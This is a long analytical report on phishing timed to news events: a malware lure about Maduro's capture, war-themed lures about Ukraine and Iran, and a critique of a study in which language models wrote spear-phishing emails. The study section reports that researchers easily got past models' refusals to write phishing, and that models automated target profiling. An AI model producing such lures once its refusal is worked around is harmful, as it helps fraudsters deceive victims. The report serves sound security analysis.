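Domain searches also miss attacks that don't use a new domain, such as fraudulent requests for donations through social media accounts or crowdfunding pages. A search for new domains containing "hurricane" or "michael" would have missed the three password pages of 2018, because they were on Microsoft's own domain.

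## The capture of Nicolás Maduro: malware built within hours

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an overnight raid on Caracas. Besides the suspicious domains that BforeAI counted, the news prompted an espionage campaign that used a file, rather than a website, as its lure. The malware carried a time stamp from only hours after the raid began. The attackers had very little to write, so they may not have needed a language model to work that quickly.

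### From the raid to the first sample

Vicens (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Chinese-linked hackers target US entities with Venezuelan-themed malware* that the malware's compilation timestamp was 06:55 GMT on 3 January (02:55 in Caracas), "just hours" after the US operation began. Compiling turns a programmer's code into a program that a computer can run, and the software that does this usually records the time in the finished file.

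At 08:27 GMT on 5 January, somebody uploaded a sample of the malware to a public service that analyses suspicious files. Maduro pleaded not guilty in a Manhattan court later that day.

The stamp and the upload are 49 hours and 32 minutes apart. If both times are right, the time to first lure was at most a little over two days. It may have been much shorter, since nobody knows when the attackers sent the file. Two days is fast but not unusually so, since in 2020 fraudsters without chatbots took two or four days to exploit Britain's lockdown with fake fines.

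### A headline on a music program

The lure was a ZIP archive named "US now deciding what's next for Venezuela". Gould's analysis for the security firm Darktrace, *Maduro Arrest Used as a Lure to Deliver Backdoor* (2026), lists two files inside it: a program called "Maduro to be taken to New York.exe" and a backdoor called "kugou.dll", which gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. The security company Acronis later named the backdoor LOTUSLITE.

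The program with Maduro's name on it was part of KuGou, a Chinese music streaming service owned by Tencent. The attackers had renamed it and used it for DLL sideloading. Many Windows programs keep some of their code in separate files called dynamic-link libraries, or DLLs, and load these by name. In DLL sideloading, an attacker puts a malicious DLL with the expected name beside a legitimate program, which then loads it and runs the attacker's code.

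Gould found that the program displayed no news about Venezuela, only a message asking the user to restart the computer and try again, and that it forced a restart if the user didn't. By then the backdoor had copied itself to a new folder and set itself to start at every login. It could list files, add to them and run commands that the attackers sent from a server. Salmon (2026) reports in *LOTUSLITE backdoor targets US policy bodies with lures* that the server was in Phoenix, Arizona, and that the backdoor disguised its traffic as ordinary web activity.

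The Venezuela theme appears only in the names of the archive and the program. The backdoor's folder was named "Technology360NB" and its startup entry "Lite360", neither of which refers to Venezuela. The attackers would only have had to rename the archive and the program to reuse the same files after a different event.

### The case for Mustang Panda

Acronis's report, published on 15 January, attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to Mustang Panda, a state-aligned group (one that researchers judge to work for a government or in its interest). The group has spied on governments, think tanks and religious institutions since at least 2012, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Mustang Panda*. The US Department of Justice said in January 2025 that China sponsors the group and has paid it to develop spying malware. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes all forms of hacking.

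Acronis based the attribution on similarities with Mustang Panda's earlier work, including the choice of servers. The group often uses political news as a lure and sideloading to start its malware. It had also used KuGou programs in earlier campaigns against European targets, according to PolySwarm's *Mustang Panda's LotusLite Backdoor* (2026).

The backdoor also contained messages in which its author denied being Russian and claimed to be Chinese. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Acronis comparing them to provocative messages in Claimloader, an older Mustang Panda tool. The resemblance helps somewhat with attribution, but the claimed nationality doesn't, because anyone could have typed it. Microsoft Research's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) describes a later version that contains the text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda". The researchers warn that a developer might have left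 such text by accident or as a boast, or planted it to mislead.

Vicens reports that the January backdoor shared code with the group's older malware, but PolySwarm writes that the attribution rests on shared methods, not reused code. Shared methods are weaker evidence, because another group could copy them from published reports more easily than it could obtain private code. Gould had noticed similarities to Mustang Panda six days before Acronis published, but judged there was too little information to name a group with confidence.

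Even less is known about the victims. Several accounts describe spear-phishing emails, but no one has published one, and Gould calls this route only likely. Acronis suspects that the recipients were US government bodies and policy organisations. Part of the evidence is that someone uploaded the sample from a US internet address, as Hive Pro's *Geopolitics as Bait* (2026) reports. The uploader may have been a recipient or a security team, but could also have been an attacker checking whether scanners would catch the file.

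Acronis also relied on the kinds of organisations that Mustang Panda has attacked before. This reasoning assumes the attribution is right, so the recipients can't be further evidence for it.

An Acronis researcher named Pontiroli told The Register that the targeting looked selective, according to Briefly's *China spies used Maduro capture as lure to phish US agencies*. That fits an archive about US plans for Venezuela, which would interest a diplomat or policy analyst far more than most people. The attackers could have reached such readers without personalisation, by choosing the right headline and a short list of addresses. But nobody has reported how many people received the archive, and Acronis doesn't know whether the attackers got into any computer.

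### What a compilation stamp can date

The malware's compilation timestamp is the main evidence that the attackers began within hours, but it may be false. It normally comes from the clock of the computer that compiled the program, which may be wrong. An attacker can also change that clock or edit the timestamp afterwards, and some programming tools write a fixed value instead of the real time.

The timestamp is at least plausible here. It is earlier than the upload, as it has to be, and a spy would have no obvious reason to fake a date that makes the work look rushed. A later version of LOTUSLITE offers a little support, because its timestamp also comes shortly before the file appeared. 0x3obad, in *MustangPanda New Backdoor LotusLite*, gives the later version's creation time as 06:34 GMT on 27 April 2026 and its first appearance as about 30 hours later. Both timestamps correspond to mid-afternoon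 in Beijing, but two files are too few to establish anyone's working hours.

Even a genuine stamp only shows when someone last compiled the program. The attackers could have written the code weeks earlier and compiled it again on 3 January after changing a single line. The April version accepts the same eight commands, with the same code numbers, as the January version that The Hacker News describes, so dating the backdoor by its April stamp would be wrong by at least 16 weeks.

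Attackers also have a reason to compile malware shortly before they use it, whatever is in the news. Security software often recognises a malicious file by its digital fingerprint, and almost any change to the file produces a new one. When Microsoft Research found its version of LOTUSLITE on 28 May, more than four months after Acronis had described the malware, only one of 72 scanners flagged it. Mustang Panda also updates its other tools frequently, according to IBM's *Trapping a Mustang Panda*. The 3 January timestamp may therefore reflect a reaction to the raid, or a routine step in a campaign the group was already preparing.

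Acronis's analysts favour the first explanation. Subhajeet Singha, who co-wrote the report, told Vicens that the hackers "were in haste" and that the work was worse than their previous efforts. Salmon also reports that the part of the malware that starts the backdoor handled errors poorly and did little to avoid detection, which suggested rapid deployment. Those are reasonable signs of hurry, but a new tool may be crude simply because it is new. Even if the attackers did rush, they may have been finishing something they had begun before the raid.

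The timestamp dates the DLL, not the lure, since anyone can rename the program and archive around the DLL without altering it. The attackers may well have compiled the backdoor before the public knew where US forces were taking Maduro, in which case they must have chosen the name "Maduro to be taken to New York" afterwards.

That name is better evidence than the timestamp that the attackers worked quickly. It would have looked out of date once Maduro reached New York, where he was in court on 5 January. The attackers probably chose it within a day or two of the raid, although they could have copied an old headline.

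### How much there was to write

The two file names contain 14 words in total and read like headlines. The attackers could have copied them from a news site or typed them in a minute. The strange restart message didn't mention the news, so they could have written it at any time.

The delivery method was old. Mustang Panda uses a tool called CLAIMLOADER with sideloading, and MITRE ATT&CK's *CLAIMLOADER* (2025) records that researchers first saw the tool in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Acronis, quoted by The Hacker News, credits "simple and well-tested techniques" combined with targeted delivery and a relevant lure.

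Attackers later used LOTUSLITE with other themes. Hackread's *Mustang Panda Hits India and S. Korea with Updated LOTUSLITE Backdoor* describes a March campaign against Indian banks and Korean political circles. ThreatLabz's *Middle East Conflict Fuels Opportunistic Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes an Iran-themed archive from the same month, which again contained a KuGou program and whose malware downloaded the backdoor. From May, attackers sent LOTUSLITE to Tibetans abroad with lures about events such as the Dalai Lama's birthday on 6 July, according to *His Holiness The Dalai Lama's 91st Birthday* (2026), a report by the Tibetan computer security team TibCERT. The attackers could prepare for a birthday months ahead, but they still used sideloading. Unlike the January lure, the Tibetan one opened a harmless PDF while the malware loaded. The attackers may not have had time to make a document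 in January. A language model could have written one quickly, which would have made the lure more convincing but no faster to send.

No published account of the January campaign reports that the attackers used AI. Acronis does report such use when it finds it, as in *BOSSAI*, which describes an operator who used 12 AI agents to attack organisations in 11 countries. Even so, the lack of reports is weak evidence that the attackers didn't use AI, since a seven-word file name would look the same whether a person or a model wrote it. DFRLab's *AI, memes, and hashtags* (2026) found that Chinese state-linked accounts responded to the capture with AI-generated memes to undermine US credibility, but this propaganda had no known connection to the malware.

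The attackers probably had most of the backdoor's code before the raid began. In that case, a model might have helped them write it in December, but it wouldn't have shortened their response to the news. If they instead wrote the backdoor from scratch after the raid began, that is where a model could have saved the most time, because they had only a few hours to write a program that could take commands, handle files and survive a restart.

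The attackers may also have written an email. If they needed an hour to write a short covering note in good English, and a model would have cut this to five minutes, the 55 minutes saved would be about 2% of the time between the timestamp and the upload. If they sent the lure only six hours after compiling the backdoor, the saving would be about 15% of that interval. Without an email, a model could have saved them perhaps a minute or two on the file names.

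## War as a lure: Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026

A war gives attackers new stories for months, while Maduro's capture stayed fresh for only a few days. Wars also interest spies and fraudsters in countries that aren't fighting. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and attackers exploited the news the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, when anyone could use a chatbot, and attackers exploited the news the next day. If language models had made news-timed phishing much faster, we might have expected lures about Iran to appear sooner than lures about Ukraine did.

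### Ukraine: lures in other people's words

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a European government body received an email whose subject line cited an emergency meeting of Ukraine's Security Council "dated 24.02.2022". *Asylum Ambuscade*, a Proofpoint report by Raggi and Cass (2022), describes an attached spreadsheet designed to install a program that downloads more malware. The email came from an account that seemed to belong to a member of the Ukrainian armed forces. Many of the targets dealt with transport, budgets or the movement of people, so the attackers may have wanted to learn how Europe was handling refugees.

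As with the Maduro archive, the attackers probably had most of the attack ready and needed only a few new words. Proofpoint had seen a very similar spreadsheet in July 2021, in emails to security experts at American companies, and judged with moderate confidence that the same group had sent both. The earlier file was called "list of participants of the briefing" and the later one "list of persons".

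Raggi and Cass noticed similarities to a group that appears to operate from Belarus, but they found no technical link. If the senders worked for Belarus, which let Russian troops invade from its territory, they might have known about the invasion in advance. But by late February, fears of an invasion had been in the news for weeks, so any attacker could have prepared for one.

Fraudsters were almost as quick. *Bitdefender Labs Sees Increased Malicious and Scam Activity Exploiting the War* (Bîzgă, 2022), from the security firm Bitdefender, dates the first scams to 25 February and the peak in fake charity emails to 2 March. Ukraine's government had asked for donations in cryptocurrency, and scammers copied the format of its appeal. One of these messages reached tens of thousands of inboxes on 2 March. Other scammers posed as UNICEF, or as a Ukrainian businessman who needed help moving $10 million.

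Unit 42's *Russia-Ukraine Cyberattacks (Updated)* describes a site that posed as part of Come Back Alive, a well-known Ukrainian fundraising campaign. The site copied the campaign's appeal almost completely, including its real bank details, but gave a different Bitcoin address. A language model would have added almost nothing, since the fraudster only had to replace one string of characters.

Other attackers tied the war to recipients' work. From 1 March, Bitdefender tracked emails that asked manufacturers to fill in a survey about their backup plans. The next day, someone posing as a South Korean medical company asked customers whether they wanted to hold an order until flights resumed. The emails in both campaigns carried malware. Messages like these could score well on the NIST scale for workplace process as well as current events.

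Government-backed groups also used the war against countries far from it. Check Point Research's *State-sponsored Attack Groups Capitalise on Russia-Ukraine War for Cyber Espionage* (2022) describes three such groups:

| Group | Suspected origin | Target | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Machete | A Spanish-speaking country | Financial organisations in Nicaragua | An article by Russia's ambassador to Nicaragua |
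| Lyceum | Iran | An Israeli energy company | A *Guardian* article on possible Russian war crimes |
| SideWinder | Possibly India | Organisations in Pakistan | A Pakistani maritime institute's document on the war's effects on Pakistan |

Lyceum's website also held a job advertisement for an "Extraction / Protective Agent" in Ukraine and a 2020 article on Russian nuclear weapons.

In all three cases in the table, the attackers got fluent, well-informed text by using something someone else had written. In SideWinder's case, the text was about the readers' own country.

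Check Point Research dates all three lures to the middle of March, about three weeks after the invasion, but these dates don't show how quickly the groups could write them. SideWinder's date is only when somebody uploaded the document to VirusTotal. Lyceum had been running its campaign for months with lures about other subjects before it added the war. The third group was targeting Nicaraguan banks and had no obvious reason to hurry.

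By the end of March, many more groups were using the war as a lure. Google's *Tracking cyber activity in Eastern Europe* (2022) reports that hackers working for the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had done so. Google also found criminals who posed as military personnel and demanded money to rescue people's relatives. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, found that most of the Ukraine-themed emails it saw were scams, and compared the pattern to the one during the pandemic.

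### Iran: six campaigns by 8 March

Proofpoint's *Iran conflict drives heightened espionage activity against Middle East targets* (2026) covers roughly the first ten days of the war and describes six campaigns by state-aligned groups. The firm uses names that begin with "UNK" for attackers it hasn't studied for long.

| Group | Suspected sponsor | Date | Theme | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
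| UNK_InnerAmbush | China | From 1 March | The death of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei; later, an alleged Israeli plot against Gulf oil and gas sites | Control computers at Middle Eastern government and diplomatic bodies |
| UNK_NightOwl | An unidentified government | 2 March | "About Escalating Situation" | Steal email passwords at a Middle Eastern ministry |
| TA473 | Belarus | 3–5 March | A European Union statement on Iran | Track which officials in Europe and the Middle East opened the file |
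| UNK_RobotDreams | Pakistan | 5 March | The effects of Iranian retaliation on Gulf security | Install a backdoor at Middle Eastern governments' offices in India |
| TA402 | Hamas | Early March | A possible US ground operation in Iran; a Gulf military alliance | Steal email passwords at a Middle Eastern government body |
| TA453 | Iran | February to 8 March | A roundtable on air defence | Steal the password of someone at a US think tank |

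(Proofpoint lists Hamas among the suspected sponsors without attaching it to a campaign, but TA402 is the only one it fits.)

Proofpoint thinks some of these groups were using the war as a new theme for their usual spying, while others had become more interested in Middle Eastern governments because of it. TA473 is the clearest sign of a change, because the firm had never seen it target governments in that region. But Proofpoint found no malware in TA473's file, which showed the reader an image and sent the reader's email address to the attackers' server, probably to record who had opened it.

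Several groups made their emails convincing by means other than good writing. TA402 wrote from a hijacked account at Iraq's foreign ministry, and UNK_NightOwl used one that seemed to belong to Syria's ministry for emergencies. After victims entered their passwords, UNK_NightOwl sent them to a real news map of the conflict. Because they got the war news they expected, they may not have noticed anything wrong.

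TA453 worked much more slowly. In February, before the war, it posed as Michael McManus, head of research at the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, and invited its target to a roundtable. It later shared a harmless PDF about the event, titled "Air Defense Depletion & Deterrence in the Middle East". The attackers sent a link to a fake login page only after building some trust, and Proofpoint observed that attempt on 8 March.

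A measure such as time to first lure doesn't fit this campaign, because the pretext existed before the strikes made it more topical. Someone who saw only the 8 March email might conclude that the group had researched a target, invented an event and built a relationship in eight days, and might credit a language model with the speed. A model could help with such a correspondence, but Proofpoint calls the approach typical of TA453 and doesn't report that the group used a model.

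### One lure that AI helped to make

UNK_InnerAmbush is the only one of the six for which there is direct evidence of AI use. Check Point Research's *China-Nexus Activity Against Qatar Observed Amid Expanding Regional Tensions* (2026) calls the lures "low-quality AI-generated" and says they impersonated the Israeli government. It describes an archive called "Strike at Gulf oil and gas facilities.zip", whose digital fingerprint matches that of an archive Proofpoint found, so both firms were looking at the same campaign.

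That finding is rare but limited. Check Point doesn't say how it recognised the AI, or whether the attackers used it for text, images or both. The archive also comes from a later wave than the 1 March emails, so it isn't evidence that AI helped the group react within a day.

The UNK_InnerAmbush lure suggests a use for AI that the Ukraine lures didn't require, which is fabricating evidence. Lyceum had a genuine article about possible Russian war crimes to copy. UNK_InnerAmbush offered supposed evidence that Israel was planning to attack Gulf oil sites and blame Iran, which it had to find or fabricate. A language model makes fabrication easier, but forgers managed without one for a long time, and nobody has reported whether this lure fooled anyone.

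The same group's emails of 1 March offered sensitive images from the US "Department of Foreign Affairs". Computer Weekly's *Iran war a melting pot for other cyber threats* points out that no such department exists, since the State Department handles American foreign policy. A model asked to write as the US foreign ministry would very probably have used the right name. The mistake therefore hints that a person wrote the message, but a model might have kept a wrong name the attackers gave it.

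In addition to Proofpoint's six campaigns, Check Point saw attackers send Qatari targets an archive on 1 March that posed as photographs of attacks on American bases in Bahrain. Check Point attributes the attack to Camaro Dragon, a group that overlaps with Mustang Panda, the suspected sender of the Maduro archive. Singh and Chang (2026) describe the same attack in *China-nexus Threat Actor Targets Arabian Gulf Region With PlugX*, as matching file fingerprints show. They found a PDF of missile strikes with a line of Arabic text, and they link the attack to Mustang Panda with medium confidence.

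The delivery method predated the strikes. Check Point Research had seen it in late December, in attacks on Turkish military targets. The malware's developers used "20260301@@@" as a decryption key, which suggests that somebody prepared at least part of it on 1 March. But they could have done that by repackaging old code, just as the hackers behind the Maduro archive could have recompiled theirs.

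Only one of Proofpoint's campaigns came from Iran, perhaps partly because the country was almost entirely offline. Unit 42 (2026) reports that Iran began to restore limited internet access in April after a 47-day outage. The firm expected government hackers inside the country to lose hours or days before switching to satellite connections.

Iranian groups also used lures unrelated to the war. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) describes one group, Nimbus Manticore, that posed as aviation and software companies during the war. Its new backdoor showed signs of AI-assisted development, so the group apparently did use AI in wartime, but for code. Evidence that Iranian hackers use AI has continued to accumulate, most recently in Sabin's *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (2026).

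### A wartime surge in invoices

The espionage campaigns reached a fairly small number of officials. The best-known figure for ordinary people and businesses in the Gulf comes from *War in the Middle East Triggers Surge in Phishing and Malware Campaigns* (Bîzgă, 2026), which again uses Bitdefender's data. Malicious emails to Gulf countries rose by about 130% on average after 28 February and peaked at nearly four times the pre-war level.

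The emails relied heavily on invoices, contracts, bank business and deliveries, so this was not a fourfold rise in phishing about the war. Two of them, for example, didn't mention the war. One, written in Arabic, thanked the reader for a forthcoming project and attached a "preliminary invoice" that was really a program for stealing passwords and controlling the computer. The other appeared to continue a conversation with a Saudi bank about a guarantee.

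In the Arabic case, the malware contacted servers with names that included "usaisraeliranwar" and "iranwarusa". Someone searching for war-related domains could have counted this as a war-themed attack, although the recipient saw only an invoice.

Bîzgă doesn't give the share of emails that mentioned the conflict, but a small share would explain little of the increase. Suppose Bitdefender caught 100 malicious emails a day before the war and 230 a day afterwards. If 5% of the 230 were about the war, those 11 or 12 emails would account for about 9% of the extra 130. War-themed emails would have to make up more than half of the 230 to account for the whole increase.

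The pandemic suggested that ordinary lures may work better when people are worried and businesses are in disarray. A message about a delayed shipment is more believable when a war is disrupting trade, even if it doesn't mention the war. If attackers sent more delivery notices for that reason, they were exploiting the news.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. A few large spam operations could have turned to the Gulf for other reasons. Bitdefender doesn't report how many emails the fourfold rise involved, and it doesn't attribute the surge to any government.

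Unit 42's count has a similar problem. By 26 March, the firm had identified 7,381 phishing addresses on 1,881 hostnames (the full names of websites), and it described the lures as conflict-themed. Some clearly were, such as a site that asked for cryptocurrency to support Iranian science and aid for Gaza, and another that asked for bank transfers to help Iranian families. But many of the examples in Unit 42's account have no obvious connection to the war. They include parcel fees for Emirates Post, telephone bills, property investments, and traffic fines from Dubai's police with a 50% discount.

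The two figures also don't measure the number of attackers. There were almost four addresses for each hostname, and one person can set up many hostnames. Unit 42's published list includes a dozen garbled variations on "iransupport", such as "kiransupportsdf" and "trdfiransupport". They look like the work of one attacker typing extra letters to get past a blocklist, which doesn't require a language model.

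New domains tell us even less. ThreatLabz found more than 8,000 with names related to the conflict, and most had no content.

Some mass phishing did depend entirely on the war. *Weaponizing Fear* (Patel, 2026) describes an email, found by the security firm Cofense, that posed as a civil defence alert. It warned of missile attacks, told people to "take cover immediately" and asked them to scan a QR code for shelter and evacuation instructions. The code took them to a page for confirming they were human, and then to a fake Microsoft login.

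Like the invented flood notice, the email contained no personal details, and Patel takes its generic, repetitive wording as a sign of a mass mailing. The sender's address, which ended in the domain of an unrelated Australian site, could also have made recipients suspicious, as could a civil defence agency's request for a Microsoft password. A language model could have improved the wording, but the attackers would still have needed a better address. Patel doesn't report how many people scanned the code.

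According to Unit 42, callers in the United Arab Emirates reportedly posed as the Ministry of Interior, asked people to confirm that they had received a national alert, and then requested their identity numbers. Unit 42 also found text messages in Hebrew that led to spyware disguised as Israel's missile warning app.

### Comparing the two wars

The published accounts allow a rough comparison:

| | Ukraine, 2022 | Iran, 2026 |
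|---|---|---|
| First known lure | The day of the invasion | The day after the first strikes |
| Suspected sponsors or origins | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, a Spanish-speaking country, possibly India and Belarus | China, Belarus, Pakistan, Hamas, Iran and an unidentified government |
| Languages in the examples | Mostly English | English, Arabic and Hebrew |
| Tailoring | Genuine articles and documents chosen to suit a country or job | Forged statements, hijacked ministry accounts and one long personal correspondence |

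There is no sign that attackers sent lures any faster, but they had little room to improve, since they can't send a lure about an event much sooner than the day it happens. The published dates also can't show a saving of a few hours, which could matter a good deal for an evacuation notice. If a model let a group send an email at 9 a.m. on 1 March instead of noon, the date would be the same.

Check Point's two reports are a poor basis for judging whether attackers became faster between 2022 and 2026, because they describe different groups with different targets. The Ukraine lures date from about three weeks after the invasion and the Qatar lures from one day after the strikes, a gap that alone would suggest attackers had become much faster. But a phishing email reported by Proofpoint, dated 24 February 2022, shows that some attackers were already much faster than those in Check Point's earlier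 report.

Speed may also matter less in a war than in a storm. Unit 42 found that the number of Ukraine-related phishing and scam sites was still rising in late March 2022, about a month after searches for "Ukraine aid" rose sharply. Patel published the fake missile alert more than five weeks after the first strikes on Iran. An alert about missiles stays current while they are still falling, and an attacker who misses the first day can use the next development.

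The range of groups was at least as wide in 2022 as in 2026. The comparison is uneven because the Ukraine list comes from several firms over more than a month, while the Iran list comes mostly from one firm over about ten days. Still, governments on several continents evidently had people who could write lures about a foreign war without a chatbot.

The 2026 examples look most different from the 2022 ones in their language. The charity emails in Bîzgă's 2022 article had English subject lines, though many of them went to South Korea, Japan and Germany. In 2026, attackers wrote in Arabic to people in the Gulf and in Hebrew to Israelis. We would expect this difference if language models had made translation easier, but also if they hadn't, because the earlier scammers wanted donations from all over the world and the later ones wanted to reach people in particular countries. Some of the later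 attackers may have been native speakers, and the Arabic line in the missile PDF was short enough for the free translation tools that existed long before ChatGPT.

The English in 2026 wasn't especially good either. A language model would easily correct the subject line "About Escalating Situation", so UNK_NightOwl evidently didn't use one to check it, or didn't think the mistake mattered. It may not have mattered, since the email seemed to come from a Syrian ministry, and a reader might not expect perfect English from one.

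The best-tailored lures from 2022 and 2026 are hard to rank. TA453's correspondence was more personal than anything in Check Point's 2022 report, but the group began it before the Iran war and was working in its usual way. SideWinder's document about the Ukraine war's effects on Pakistan probably suited its readers better than a vague offer of secret photographs suited diplomats in 2026. Hijacked accounts helped attackers in both wars.

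### What the wars can show about language models

The Ukraine cases are most useful as a check on claims that AI was behind later attacks. In 2022, attackers were already producing fluent lures that suited their readers and appeared within a day of an event. These features therefore don't show that a model wrote a lure in 2026, even if most attackers that year did use models.

Comparing 2022 with 2026 can't measure how much language models helped attackers, because other things changed too. The groups were mostly different, and those active in both years had four more years of practice by 2026. The targets shifted from European officials and donors around the world to governments and businesses in the Gulf. Iran's own hackers lost their normal internet connections just when they would have been most active.

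Firms also changed how they report attacks. By 2026, analysts had good reason to look for AI, and Check Point reported its use when it found it. As with the Maduro archive, the lack of such reports about the other lures is only weak evidence that attackers made them without AI.

Even Unit 42's own counts from 2022 and 2026 can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. For February and March 2022, the firm counted 11,637 new domains that looked suspicious because they imitated Ukraine-related sites or used related words, whether or not anyone used them for fraud. Its 2026 count of 1,881 covers only hostnames with phishing pages. The 2026 figure is 84% lower, but this doesn't show whether war-themed phishing rose or fell.

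A better test would follow one group through several events, before and after it had access to a model. Mustang Panda is the closest case to this. Google's *An update on the threat landscape*, from early March 2022, describes a file called "Situation at the EU borders with Ukraine.zip" that the group sent to European organisations. In January 2026 the group probably built the Maduro archive within about two days, and in March it may have sent the Bahrain photographs within one day.

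The group may have become faster, taking up to two weeks in 2022 and a single day in 2026. But Google doesn't give the date of the first Ukrainian file, so the group may have sent it well before Google wrote about it. Researchers also aren't certain that Mustang Panda was behind either of the 2026 lures. The difference in themes could affect the timing too, since a lure about missile strikes could work as soon as they happened, while a file about the EU's borders made more sense once refugees had started to arrive there.

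## The 101-person experiment and the spread of its 54% figure

A controlled experiment can show how many more people click when a language model writes the message, which the cases so far cannot. In the best-known one, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested 101 people and found a click rate of 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, against 12% for ordinary phishing. The results appear in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. People who quote the 54% figure often leave out that emails written by humans did equally well.

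### Four groups of emails

The researchers, most of them at Harvard, recruited students and others connected with universities through flyers and mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field when they signed up. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails, but waited until afterwards to tell them about the phishing and the recording of clicks.

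They then assigned each person at random to one of four groups.

The control group received an email adapted from real spam, which invited "researchers" to an eight-week workshop costing $320.

The human experts were the researchers themselves. They wrote a single email and sent it to everyone in the second group. In it, a supposed researcher at a well-known university offered research assistant positions in many fields, with an application deadline.

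For the third group, an automated tool researched each person and wrote the emails. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of the person's interests, projects and colleagues, usually from two to five sources. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on that profile. One example, aimed at one of the researchers, praised a recent paper and proposed working together on a related project.

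The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but the researchers could correct the profile or the text first. They corrected 8% of the profiles and 48% of the texts, mostly by changing a few words.

| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Click rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35–71% |
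| Automated with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37–73% |

(Most of the counts are worked out from the published percentages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and described the wrong person in 4%. But the tool already had each person's university and field from the sign-up form, which made the right person easier to find than it would be for a criminal with only a list of email addresses.

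The term "fully automated" also omits the considerable work the researchers put into the model's instructions, which ran to more than 2,000 characters and drew on established persuasion techniques. Most models refused when asked outright for phishing emails, but the researchers easily got around this. They point out that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent.

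Every link led to a harmless survey, so the experiment measured clicks but not how many people would have given up a password. The tool also didn't have to build a fake login page. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the version of Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' study that a journal published in February 2026, cites two studies of that part of an attack. Begou and colleagues explored in 2023 whether ChatGPT could produce complete phishing kits, including copies of websites, and Roy and colleagues (2024) studied phishing sites made by four models.

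### A good offer against a bad one

The gap in click rate between the control email and the others is too large to be due to chance. The automated emails' rate was 42 percentage points higher than the control's, and the true difference is probably at least 20 points.

The control email was a weak lure, whoever wrote it. It asked for money, while the experts' email offered work. Its first sentence had a grammatical mistake. The published text also advertises a workshop starting on 1 February 2024, although the deadlines in the other published emails were in November of that year. If the control group received that text at about the same time as the other emails were sent, the offer had expired nine months earlier.

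The experts' email is a fairer comparison, and it did as well as the automated ones, but the groups were too small to show that the two methods are equally good. Each 54% could be off by almost 20 points in either direction, and the difference between them by about 28. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 people in each group. The comparison between the two automated groups is just as uncertain. Fourteen people clicked in each, and the rates differ only because one group had an extra member.

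In 11 of the experts' 24 emails, the link also mistakenly extended past the phrase "list of available projects" to cover the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 people (73%) clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended (38%). Heiding and colleagues consider whether the larger link was easier to notice, or whether a human-looking mistake made the email more believable, but with so few people the difference may well be chance. Still, if they had sent all 24 emails correctly and 38% of people had clicked, the headline might have been that AI beats human experts.

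The 54% is also hard to apply to ordinary inboxes. The participants had just told the researchers about their interests and agreed to receive emails based on them, so a message about research in their field can't have been very surprising. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true rates might be higher than those they measured, because only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, and some of the others may never have seen the email. Both effects are possible, but a later field experiment with 7,700 university recipients found lower click rates.

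The most interesting result for news-timed phishing may be how well the shared email worked. It contained no details about anyone's projects or publications, but it suited its readers because they were all students or researchers, just as a flood notice is relevant to everyone in the affected area. About 40% of the comments from the two automated groups mentioned personal details as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group, but the automated emails did not get noticeably more clicks.

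The journal version reports the same experiment with the same click rates. It adds margins of error and acknowledges that the researchers' method of sorting participants' comments wasn't rigorous. The researchers did not repeat the test with newer models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were far behind the best models by the time the journal published the paper, so the results are weak evidence of what models could do by then.

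The researchers argue that models improved quickly between 2023 and 2024. They rated 71% of the automated emails in 2024 as needing no changes, compared with 25% a year earlier. The 2023 ratings are all multiples of 25%, so they may be based on as few as four emails.

### Thirty-four minutes per person

The evidence that AI saves time is stronger. Two of the researchers did the tool's job by hand for four people, averaging 23 minutes and 27 seconds on research and 10 minutes and 10 seconds on writing, or about 34 minutes per person. Correcting the tool's work took 2 minutes and 41 seconds, so they claim a 92% saving. Their profit estimates use 4 minutes and 24 seconds for the assisted emails, which would make the saving 87%. The fully automated version needed no human work on individual emails and cost about four cents per email.

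Four people is a very small sample. But the saving is so large that it would survive a big error in the 34 minutes.

How much this helps an attacker depends on the lure. About 70% of the manual time went into research, which a mass-mailed flood notice doesn't need. Its sender would save perhaps ten minutes of writing in total, however many people received it.

The time saved could be decisive for someone who wants to send 100 personalised emails about the flood to engineers and officials. At 34 minutes each, writing them by hand would take one person about 57 hours, and the flood might be over by then. A tool like this one could personalise them while the flood is still in the news. The experiment didn't test that, because none of the published emails referred to a current event.

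### Where "50 times more profitable" comes from

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what each method would earn. Their model comes down to this:

profit per hour = (click rate × share of clicks that pay × payment − cost of sending) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

They subtract a wage because the attacker could have taken an ordinary job instead. They set the payment at $136, an industry estimate of the average gain from a successful attack. They have no reliable figure for the share of clicks that lead to a payment, so they use three rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. Each email costs one cent for domains, plus four cents if the attacker uses language models.

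At the middle rate, each automated email earns 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72, which leaves $1.67 after costs. In the model, each email takes one minute, so an hour brings in about $100. Subtracting the average US hourly wage of $34.55 leaves a profit of about $66.

An expert's email earns slightly more because it has the same click rate without the four-cent cost. But in the model each one takes the expert 30 minutes, so an hour brings in only about $3.

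| Share of clicks that pay | Human experts | Automated | Automated with human help |
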